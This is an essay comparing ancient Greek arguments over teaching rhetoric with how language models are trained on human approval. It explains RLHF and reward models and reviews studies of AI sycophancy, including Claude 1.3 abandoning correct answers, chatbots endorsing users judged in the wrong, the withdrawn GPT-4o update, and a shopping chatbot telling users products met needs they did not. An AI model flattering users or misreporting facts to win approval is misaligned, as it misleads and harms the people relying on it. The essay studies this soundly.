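# Ancient arguments about teaching persuasion, and training AI models on human approval

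## What did the Greeks quarrel over, and how are models trained on approval?

Rhetoric, the practice and teaching of persuasive speech, became a subject of paid instruction in the Greek cities of the fifth century BC, above all in Athens, where citizens settled lawsuits and public policy by listening to speeches and voting. In the fourth century, three thinkers who taught there, Isocrates, Plato and Aristotle, disagreed over whether anyone can teach persuasion separately from knowledge of the truth, and what to do about it if so. The same dispute now applies to the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers shape these models partly by preference training, in which they collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. This gives the model a great deal of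 practice at winning approval, and researchers can measure separately whether it also makes the model more accurate.

### Voting on speeches

Athenian courts had no public prosecutors and no professional judges or lawyers. A citizen with a grievance summoned his opponent, gathered evidence and argued the case himself before a panel of fellow citizens. Bers and Lanni, in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*, put the yearly pool of jurors at 6,000 men aged thirty or over. Officials drew panels from this pool by lot. The smallest panels had 201 members, and some important cases went to 2,001. Aristotle writes in *Athenian Constitution* (chapter 68) that most courts had 500. The presiding magistrate, also an amateur, did not explain the law to the jurors or stop a speaker who strayed from the point. Litigants quoted whatever laws suited them, and some quoted none. Once both sides had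 used up their time on the water-clock, the jurors voted without formal deliberation. They gave no reasons, and nobody could appeal.

The case therefore depended mostly on the speech. A litigant with money could buy a speech from a professional and deliver it as if unprepared, often adding that he knew nothing of courts. But many jurors had served before, and they heckled. Bers and Lanni suggest that the shouting let jurors share what they knew of the laws and the witnesses, as a rough substitute for deliberation. Plato, an enemy of the democracy, saw the shouting as a sign of bad justice.

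The Assembly, which decided on everything from war to ferry regulations, worked in a similar way. Any male citizen in good standing could come forward when the herald asked who wished to speak, and most votes were by show of hands, even votes to condemn a general. The Assembly did consult experts on some matters, as Blackwell (2003) notes in *Athenian Democracy*, drawing on Plato's *Protagoras* (319b–d). For shipbuilding it sent for shipwrights, and it laughed down anyone else who tried to advise, however rich or well-born. But a smith or a shoemaker could speak as readily as a landowner on how to govern the city. Good speakers were therefore least restricted on questions where the audience recognised no experts. The Athenians knew that speakers might mislead them, and the herald opened each meeting by cursing anyone who would do so.

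### Paid teachers and a hostile witness

Under these arrangements, a man could come to lead the city by speaking well, or lose a lawsuit he had done nothing to deserve because he spoke badly. Teachers came to meet the demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) describes a new profession of educators who toured the Greek world and taught many subjects, with an emphasis on public speaking and success in life. Until then, the Greek word *sophistēs* had meant a sage or an expert. The sophists belonged to no organisation and shared no doctrine. Kahn's *Sophists* (1998) ranks rhetoric as the most important thing they taught and notes that they earned very large sums.

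Two of them matter most for the later quarrel. Protagoras of Abdera (about 490–420 BC) openly called himself a sophist. In Plato's dialogue he offers to teach good judgment in running a household and a city (*Protagoras* 318e–319a). Later writers credit him with the thesis that every matter has two opposed arguments, and with the notorious promise to make the weaker argument the stronger. Gorgias of Leontini, in Sicily, specialized in rhetoric and made fun of colleagues for promising to teach virtue (*Meno* 95c). He led an embassy to Athens in 427 BC and persuaded the Athenians to form an alliance against Syracuse, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)*.

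Nearly all the sophists' writings are lost, and much of what survives about them comes from Plato, who was not a neutral source. Athens had executed his teacher Socrates in 399 BC, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Plato worked hard to show that his fellow citizens had been wrong to take Socrates for a sophist. He was also a small child when Protagoras died, so the speeches he gives Protagoras cannot be reports of what he heard. *Sophistic Method and Practice* (2020) points out that Plato concentrated on sophists in Athens, because their influence on the city's young men worried him, although sophists worked all over the Greek world.

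This is a reason to be cautious about Plato's portraits, but hardly a reason to discard them. He treats Protagoras with some respect, and he did not invent the charge of dishonest cleverness. Aristophanes had already put it on stage in 423 BC in *The Clouds*, a comedy in which a debtor sends his son to Socrates to learn the Weaker Argument so that the family can cheat its creditors. Plato's arguments about persuasion also don't depend on whether he was fair to the people he aimed them at. If someone can be skilled at pleasing audiences without having knowledge, it makes little difference whether the historical Gorgias practised that skill.

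### Isocrates, Plato and Aristotle

Isocrates (436–338 BC) opened a school in Athens in the 390s. *Isocrates and His Work on Rhetoric and Philosophy* presents him as more a writer than a performer, who composed polished political speeches for his students to imitate and looked down on those who wrote for the courts. He called his teaching philosophy, a word that then had no settled meaning. He held that human beings cannot have a science that tells them what to do or say, and that the wise are those whose opinions usually hit on the best course (*Antidosis* 271). A teacher should therefore train talented pupils in judgment and speech together, through practice. He thought that no art could put justice into a bad nature, but that studying political speech could encourage justice (*Against the Sophists* 21).

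Plato (about 427–347 BC) founded the Academy a few years later. The sharpest attack is in his *Gorgias* (462b–465e), where he argues that rhetoric as its teachers practise it is not a craft but a knack for gratifying people. They rely on habit and cannot explain why it works. In the *Phaedrus* (259e–272b) he allows that a real craft of speaking could exist, but only for a speaker who knows the truth about his subject and understands the kinds of soul he is addressing.

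Aristotle (384–322 BC) spent twenty years at the Academy and took a position that neither of the others would have accepted. He held that rhetoric is the ability to see in each case the available means of persuasion (*Rhetoric* 1355b26), and that a teacher can teach it systematically even though a bad man may misuse it. The risk of misuse did not trouble him because he believed that true and just things are by nature stronger than their opposites (1355a21–22). If they lose in court, he thought, their advocates have argued badly, so honest people should learn to argue.

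The three agreed on more than they admitted. None of them trusted an audience to prefer what was good for it. Isocrates complained that most people enjoy things that are against their own interests and would rather hear fiction than useful advice (*To Nicocles* 45–48). They disagreed about whether anyone has the knowledge a speaker should have, and about how much harm persuasion does without that knowledge.

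### How preference training works

A language model begins as a program that continues text. In a very long first stage, called pretraining, developers adjust it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a large part of the internet. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not converse. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then ran on into executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, answered in two sentences and stopped. This further training is called post-training, and preference training is one part of it.

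The classic method dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. The method, best known for its use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as follows.

In the first step, people write good answers to sample requests, called demonstrations, and the developer trains the model to imitate them word by word. According to Lambert, this step used about 10,000 examples in the InstructGPT era. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration advises a polite apology, a reasonable explanation and a new date.

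Paired comparisons come next. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a rater, a person the developer pays to judge answers, marks the better one. In the tutorial's example, the losing answer tells the student to say he was busy and let the professor deal with it. Neither answer makes a claim the rater could check, so the rater is judging tact. Many comparisons do involve facts, but Lambert warns that even then the winner is only the better of the answers on offer, and both may be wrong. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, which developers commonly reduce to a win or loss before training.

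Comparisons are slow and costly to collect, so the developer uses them to build a substitute for the rater. This is the reward model: a copy of the language model, altered so that it reads a request and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answer A has score *r*(A) and answer B has score *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

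$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, about 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and about 95% if it scores 3 points higher. It falls to about 27% if A scores 1 point lower. An Athenian panel of 500 jurors choosing at these odds would split about 366 to 134 on a 1-point difference. Only the difference affects the probability, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning without another to compare it with.

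Developers train the reward model by finding scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores answer A 1 point higher than answer B. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the adjustment narrows the gap between the scores of these two answers and of others like them. Over many comparisons, the probabilities implied by the scores settle near the proportions in the data. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference in scores is almost exactly 1.

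The score measures how reliably people choose one answer over another. Zeng and colleagues show that the logistic formula follows if each answer has a fixed worth, raters perceive that worth plus a random error from a suitable distribution, and they pick whichever answer seems to be worth more. Under this derivation, the formula treats disagreement as noise around one common scale of worth. If 27 raters in 100 prefer B because they want something different from an answer, or because they alone noticed a mistake in A, the formula treats their choices the same way as lapses of attention. An answer's truth affects its score only to the extent that raters recognise and reward it.

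In the last step, optimisation, the developer gives the language model new requests, scores its answers with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 requests, after the reward model had learned from raters' comparisons of answers to 33,000 requests. The scores used in this step came from the reward model rather than the raters.

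An unrestrained push for high scores goes wrong, because the reward model is dependable only for answers that resemble those the raters compared. Elsewhere a high score may be an accident. So the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximises

$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{drift}$$

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The developer chooses a number, β, that sets how heavily drift counts. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e* raised to the power (score/β).

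If the starting model gives only two answers to a request, A and B, equally often, and A scores 1 point higher, the effect of training depends on β. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, the same share as the raters who prefer it. With β = 10, the penalty dominates and the model gives A barely over 52% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99.995% of the time, so a light penalty makes the model almost always give A even though more than a quarter of raters don't prefer it. If the starting model had given A only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise that to under 3%, while β = 0.1 would still raise it above 99%.

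In practice nobody can list all possible answers, so developers approximate this solution by sampling answers and making many small adjustments to the model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, has the same goal but skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. Under either method, the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from the starting model. If the starting model already tended to give a certain smooth but false answer, the trained model can keep giving it without adding to the penalty.

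### Hired raters and users

Developers collect human approval in two ways. Lambert reports that the datasets behind the most popular models come from professional raters, usually hired through specialised vendors. The developer and vendor agree on long written instructions covering priorities and corner cases, and the judgments arrive in weekly batches. Lambert considers a six-week contract worth about half a million dollars small. These raters apply a set definition of a good answer and have no personal need for the answer.

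User feedback is approval that people give while using a finished product. They press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose between two chatbot answers shown side by side. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce such a choice from ChatGPT and presume the result will help train a later reward model. They may be right, but companies also use such votes only to compare models, and Lambert says the use depends on the application. Users have no instructions to follow. They know their own situation better than any rater could, and they have feelings about it.

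Aristotle noticed a similar difference between audiences (*Rhetoric* 1354b22–1355a3). Members of an assembly, he wrote, are deciding about their own affairs, so it is enough to show them that the facts are as the speaker claims. Jurors are deciding about someone else's, and listen partly for their own enjoyment, so it pays to win them over. By that reasoning the hired rater should be the easier one to charm and the user the harder. There is an obvious objection: a person with a stake in the answer may want one answer in particular. Developers worry about this even within the hired workforce. Lambert mentions a question that goes back to John Schulman, one of the researchers behind RLHF, of whether the person who wrote a request should also be the one who judges the replies. Separating the two might limit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense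 of accuracy or the user's good. (The Athenian *sykophantēs* was something else, a man who brought frivolous lawsuits, often in the hope of a settlement.)

Annotators in both groups often disagree with each other. Lodoen and Orchard report that OpenAI's annotators, who were screened for agreement, agreed 76% of the time, and Anthropic's agreed 63% of the time. These rates are roughly what the formula predicts. If A scores 1 point higher, each rater has a 73% chance of preferring it, so two raters will agree only 61% of the time. Differences of around 1 point are therefore normal in the data, and the optimisation step still acts on them.

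### What else goes into a current model

RLHF made up most of post-training in early 2023, but it no longer does. Lambert divides current practice into imitation of demonstrations, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Tülu 3, from late 2024, is one of the few large recipes published in full. It used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 checkable problems. Training for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 relied far more on checkable problems and added preference reward models near the end, for polish. Several developers now train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train a final model to match all of them.

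Other models now write most of the demonstrations and supply many of the preference judgments that people used to provide, sometimes by applying written principles. Human judgments are still valuable for preference data, which the leading laboratories treat as a competitive asset. But according to Lambert, nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and machine judgments used to train the newest models.

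This limits what anyone can learn from a finished chatbot. If it flatters, or argues well for something false, the cause might be the raters, the users, the demonstrations or the internet text it was trained on. The informative experiments compare one model before and after preference training, or change only the source of approval.

### Speaker, audience and teacher

In a comparison with Athens, the model corresponds to the speaker, the raters and users to the audience, and the developer to the teacher. The fit is close in some respects. A juror cast one ballot for one of two parties without giving a reason, and a rater's judgment usually reaches the reward model without a reason too. When the law fixed no penalty for an offence, each side proposed one and the jurors chose between the two, which is effectively a paired comparison.

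The comparison is weaker in other respects. The two Athenian speakers were opponents, so each had good reason to expose the other's falsehoods. The two answers a rater compares commonly come from the same model or closely related ones, because, as Lambert reports, comparisons work best on the output of the model being trained. If both answers contain the same error, there is no opponent to point it out. Unlike Gorgias, the developer also chooses the audience, pays it and writes its instructions.

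Ancient rhetorical training and preference training differ in who the teacher is. A pupil of Protagoras learned from him and faced the jury afterwards. The verdict might ruin the pupil, but it could change how he spoke only if he drew a lesson from it. In preference training, the audience does the teaching, because its votes change how the model responds through a reward model that the developer sets up. Lodoen and Orchard add that the influence also runs the other way, since people then learn from the models.

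Plato came closest to imagining this kind of training. In the *Republic* (492a–c), Socrates says that the public, who accuse the sophists of corrupting the young, are themselves the greatest sophists. In assemblies, courts and theatres, they shout their praise and blame until a young man calls the same things good and bad as they do, and no private teaching can withstand them. A model's developers have more control than that private teacher, because they decide how much approval counts by setting β and choosing the other training signals.

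## Is skill at winning approval a craft or a knack for pleasing?

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Gorgias's young follower Polus asks Socrates which craft rhetoric is, and Socrates answers that it isn't one (462b). He calls it an *empeiria*, a knack picked up by experience, for producing gratification and pleasure. He says that cookery is another such knack and that both are branches of flattery, or *kolakeia* (463a–b). What AI researchers call sycophancy corresponds to *kolakeia*, although the English word comes from *sykophantēs*, the Athenian term for a malicious prosecutor.

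### Four crafts and their imitations

A body can look healthy when it isn't, and often only a doctor or a trainer can tell. Socrates thinks the same is true of the soul (464a). He lists four crafts that look after the real condition of body and soul, and pairs each with a kind of flattery that is mistaken for it.

| Craft | Looks after | Flattery that passes for it |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics | Body | Adornment |
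| Medicine | Body | Cookery |
| Legislation | Soul | Sophistry |
| Justice | Soul | Rhetoric |

Socrates uses "justice" to mean the work of the courts. He pairs it with medicine because both correct what has gone wrong, while gymnastics and legislation keep things in order. He states the scheme as a geometer would, saying that rhetoric is to justice as cookery is to medicine (465c).

Plato gives two reasons for denying that flattery is a craft (465a). Flatterers aim at what is pleasant and ignore what is best. They also have no account of the nature of the things they use, so they cannot give the cause of anything they do. Socrates repeats the point to Callicles (501a), saying that a doctor has studied the patient's nature and the reasons for the treatment and can explain both, while a cook only remembers what usually happens and pleases people that way.

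The complaint about aims would fail if pleasure and good were the same thing, as Callicles at first maintains. Socrates replies that a thirsty man who drinks feels the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking together, and that both stop together (495e–497d). Doing well and doing badly are opposites, so nobody does both at once in the same respect. Socrates concludes that pleasure and pain are not the same as good and bad.

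Plato faults the knack for pleasing on two separate grounds: its practitioners don't aim at what is good for people, and they can't explain why their methods work. A grandmother may give a child a cough remedy for the child's own good without knowing why it works, and a competent poisoner can explain everything he does. Plato treats the two failings as one because he thinks nobody can find what is best for a patient without studying the patient.

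Socrates also thinks the result depends on who judges. If a cook and a doctor had to compete before children, or before men as foolish as children, over which of them understood good and bad food, the doctor would starve to death (464d–e). Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates predicts that in court he would be like a doctor whom a cook accuses before a jury of children (521e). The cook would tell the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter things, whereas the cook gave them plenty of everything nice. The doctor could truthfully answer that he did it for their health, but the children would shout him down (522a). Such a cook would be both a flatterer and a sycophant in the Athenian sense, someone who brings malicious prosecutions.

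The children are right about everything they can taste, including that the medicine is bitter. But they have to vote today, and they can't connect the medicine with being well next month.

### The keeper of the beast

After the remark that the public is the greatest sophist, Plato's Socrates compares the paid teachers of Athens to a man who keeps a large, strong animal (*Republic* 493a–c). By living with it, the man learns how to approach it, what makes it savage or gentle, and what its noises mean. He calls this wisdom, organizes it into a system and teaches it. He has no idea which of the animal's desires are good or bad, so he calls whatever pleases it "good" and whatever annoys it "bad". Socrates says the teachers are like him because they teach whatever the crowd believes when it assembles.

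This fairly describes how developers use a reward model. They fit it to people's choices, then treat higher-scoring answers as better.

Plato's keeper may be very good at predicting the animal, but he is wrong to call what he has learned wisdom. Making a reward model more accurate would therefore not resolve Plato's objection, because the model would only get better at predicting what pleases people.

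Unlike the beast, raters can follow instructions, so a developer can tell them to check facts and mark down flattery. If the raters manage it, an answer has to be good to please them.

### Flattery in chatbots

If Plato's charge applies to AI models, a model trained on approval will flatter people, and they will like the flattery even when it harms them. Researchers can test both predictions.

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants, all now long out of date, on four kinds of task. In one task, they asked a factual question, then said they didn't think the answer was right and asked if the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. They also analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that raters were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the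 user's views. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

People who ask for personal advice often make no factual claim that a model could wrongly accept, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models endorse what the user has done. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one such post, quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained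 that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models were simply more lenient than Reddit users by presenting 1,591 quarrels from both sides. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. No moral standard, lenient or strict, would produce that pattern, but the keeper of the beast would, since he calls good whatever pleases the animal in front of him.

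Cheng, Lee and colleagues also ran three experiments on how flattery affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or found fault with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. In the three experiments, people who were flattered felt about 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right than people who were criticised, and were about 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

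The paper's earlier version, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covers two of the experiments. In both, participants also rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality and trusted the model 6% to 9% more. Their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher.

This supports Plato on the direction of the effect but not on its size. In his example the doctor starves, whereas here the ratings differed by only 9%. The live experiment also can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of blame, because the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Nor does anyone know which of the 800 participants had actually behaved badly.

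### Does flattery have to be noticed?

Some critics think much of this research measures the wrong thing. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies asked how people perceive the behaviour. Many use a second language model as the judge. They argue that "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win approval, so without evidence about people's perceptions, researchers should use a plainer term such as "agreeableness bias". *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) raises the same concern about automated judges.

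They are right that a claim about pleasing people needs evidence that the people were pleased, and the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments supply some. But flattery should not be limited to what the user perceives as flattery, because it works best on people who don't notice it. In the 2025 version, participants described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as the critical one. Plato defines flattery by what it aims at and what it neglects, so measuring it requires comparing the answer with what would have been good for the user. That comparison is difficult where people disagree about what is good, and a panel of Reddit users is a rough substitute for the kind of expert judgment a doctor has.

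### The update OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release. It first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

In a longer statement in May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users'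 response than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

That is close to Plato's contest, with the testers as the doctor and the trial users as the jury. But flattery predates this update, since the GPT-4o replies that Cheng and colleagues showed to participants came from a version dated November 2024. A developer can also measure and penalise flattery, which no Athenian speaker could expect a jury to do. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites OpenAI's account of withdrawing the update and of a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

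### How much comes from the raters?

OpenAI partly blamed user feedback. The newest measurements reflect less badly on hired raters, and on preference training in general, than we would expect from Plato's argument.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons between AI answers. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset built with crowdworkers, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

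The gap was often widest where the user was right, at about 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. The raters are mostly unlike children choosing whatever pleases them, though Chatbot Arena voters sometimes do choose that way.

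Training could turn raters' slight preference for agreeable answers into a much stronger tendency in the model. When the two answers in an HH-RLHF comparison differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.35 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a model starts out giving an agreeable and a critical answer equally often, and the answers differ in nothing else the raters care about. If β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 1, training raises the agreeable answer's share to 59%. If β is 0.1, a light penalty, the share rises to about 97%.

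In practice this amplification seems to be smaller, at least in the models that researchers can inspect. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small models whose makers publish a copy from each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. On the personal-advice test, adapted from *ELEPHANT*, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models, which had only been through pretraining, to 74–84% after training on demonstrations.

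This means preference training did not directly cause the flattery in those three models, but it may have done so indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models, which had been through preference training themselves, wrote many of the demonstrations. A small model could therefore pick up flattery without any contact with raters, just as a young Athenian could learn the crowd's opinions from a paid teacher before he spoke in the Assembly. Nobody outside the large laboratories can check whether this happened.

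Other evidence points back towards the later stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every version with further training. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. The tests may explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues used SycEval, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* criticises that benchmark for varying the timing and the strength of the user's objection at the same time. Base models also produce many garbled replies, which are hard to score.

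What a model is told about the user also matters. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The models received no further training, but the profile gave them the kind of knowledge the keeper has of his particular animal.

### Rating the advice afterwards

Children could judge between the cook and the doctor if they voted after the food had taken effect. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this idea. A rater who judges advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. A model can therefore earn a high rating by making the rater too hopeful. Hindsight feedback removes that incentive because the rater sees the outcome before judging.

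Real consequences take time to appear and are sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulated them. Their chatbot advised shoppers who could not see the products' features. In one example, the shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. The model trained on immediate ratings gave the answer that two did, while the model trained with hindsight gave the answer that none did.

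The researchers then tested both models on 200 people. Participants consulted a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers also scored each participant's decision. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

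| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at the time, but those who used the one trained on immediate ratings ended up, on average, worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is a measured example, in adults, of the problem Plato illustrated with a jury of children.

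The method still needs more testing. During training, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the shopper and the rater, and people took part only in the final trial. The television example is also easy to judge, because the buyer quickly finds out whether the set has 8K resolution and knows which advice to blame.

Plato saw that people don't always recognize what harmed them, even in hindsight (518c–e). He writes that people whom caterers have stuffed with rich food fall ill only after some time. Too ignorant to trace the illness to the caterers, they blame whoever is advising them at the time and go on praising the caterers. Similarly, someone who accepts a chatbot's view of a family quarrel may lose touch with a brother over several years, and will probably blame the brother. Hindsight feedback suits purchases, repairs and code, where results come soon and have a clear cause, much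 better than it suits the personal advice that Cheng and colleagues studied.

### Knacks that work

Plato's complaint about aims is weaker than he makes it sound, because pleasing someone and helping them often require the same thing. Most people who ask for a spreadsheet formula are pleased if it works and annoyed if it fails. Agreeing with a user's true claim is both pleasing and correct. A cook's food usually nourishes people as well as pleasing them. The complaint applies when what pleases someone doesn't help them and the person judging can't tell, and those cases have to be identified one by one.

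A different objection to the demand for an explanation is that a treatment can work without one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and it worked throughout. Greek doctors could explain their treatments at length in terms of the body's fluids, but much of what they said was false. By Plato's test they look more like craftsmen than the doctors who prescribed aspirin, but a patient should have preferred the aspirin. If careful trials show that a method does people good, it can be trusted in cases like those tested, even if no one can explain how it works.

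An explanation is most useful outside that range, because it shows when the usual routine will fail. A doctor who knows why a treatment works can keep to it when a patient complains about the taste and change it when the patient mentions an allergy. Yao and colleagues looked for something similar in models by measuring how firmly each one held an answer before the user objected. When the user objected by naming an alternative, most of the models that had been through later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

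## Can a speaker persuade without knowing the subject?

Gorgias tells Socrates early in Plato's *Gorgias* that an orator can persuade juries, councils and assemblies, and that anyone with this power will have the doctor for a slave (452e). He doesn't claim that the orator knows any medicine. In reply, Socrates accepts that an ignorant speaker can be more convincing than an expert, but only to people who are ignorant too. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato adds a second reply, in which Socrates argues that even a speaker who wants to deceive people has to know the truth first.

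### Gorgias and his brother's patients

Socrates begins by distinguishing belief from knowledge, on the grounds that a belief can be false but knowledge cannot (454c–455a). Persuasion can produce either. A teacher of arithmetic, for example, persuades his pupils and gives them knowledge, but Gorgias agrees that orators in the courts produce only belief. Socrates offers the excuse that nobody could teach such a large crowd about such important matters in so little time.

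Socrates then points out that the Assembly consults experts when it appoints doctors or builds harbours (455b–c). Gorgias replies that Athens owes its docks and walls to the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were politicians. Plato has him add that he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them when his brother couldn't (456b). Gorgias also says that if an orator and a doctor competed before any city's assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it if he wanted it.

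At the bedside, the doctor has already chosen the treatment and Gorgias only has to persuade the patient to accept it. His ignorance does no harm because he is relying on the doctor's knowledge. But in the assembly he is arguing against a doctor, and if he wins, the city gets a physician who can't treat anyone.

Socrates questions the second feat (459a–c). Gorgias admits that he meant the orator would be more convincing "to the crowd", and that the crowd means people who don't know, since an orator would not outdo a doctor in front of other doctors. So the orator needs no knowledge of the subject, only some device that makes him seem to know more than the experts. Unembarrassed, Gorgias asks if it isn't very convenient to match all the professionals after learning a single art.

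The limit would be more reassuring if people who know a subject were hard to sway on it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested people on common sense, where nearly everyone is an expert. They used 100 everyday questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one, and asked people to rate how plausible an answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The raters also read short arguments, written by GPT-4o, for the answer, against it, or both. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms.

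On questions about social situations, people rated right answers about 4.1 when they saw no argument and 2.7 when they read GPT-4o's argument against them. Ratings of wrong answers rose from about 2.3 to 2.8 when people read an argument in their favour. On average, people therefore rated a wrong answer that GPT-4o had defended slightly above a right answer that it had attacked. On questions of general common sense, right answers still scored higher, at 3.3 to 2.9. When people read arguments for both sides, right answers still lost about 0.7 points.

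Knowing about bedrooms protected people from persuasion less than Socrates would expect. But a plausibility rating is easier to change than a conviction, and it isn't foolish to lower one after remembering that people share bedrooms. Ratings of correct answers even fell slightly when GPT-4o argued *for* them, perhaps because, as Palta and colleagues suggest, calling something obvious "plausible" understates how likely it is.

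### Why listeners fall back on opinion

The historical Gorgias gave his own explanation of the orator's power in the *Encomium of Helen*, a showpiece speech translated in Rosamond Kent Sprague's collection *The Older Sophists* (1972). He defends Helen, whom the poets blamed for the Trojan War. He considers four possible causes of her voyage to Troy (the gods, force, speech and love) and argues that she is blameless whichever it was. To excuse her if the cause was speech, he has to show that words can overpower a person as force does. He calls speech a powerful lord (section 8) and compares its effect on the soul to that of drugs on the body (section 14). Some speeches, he says, cheer people up, some frighten them, and some bewitch them with an evil persuasion.

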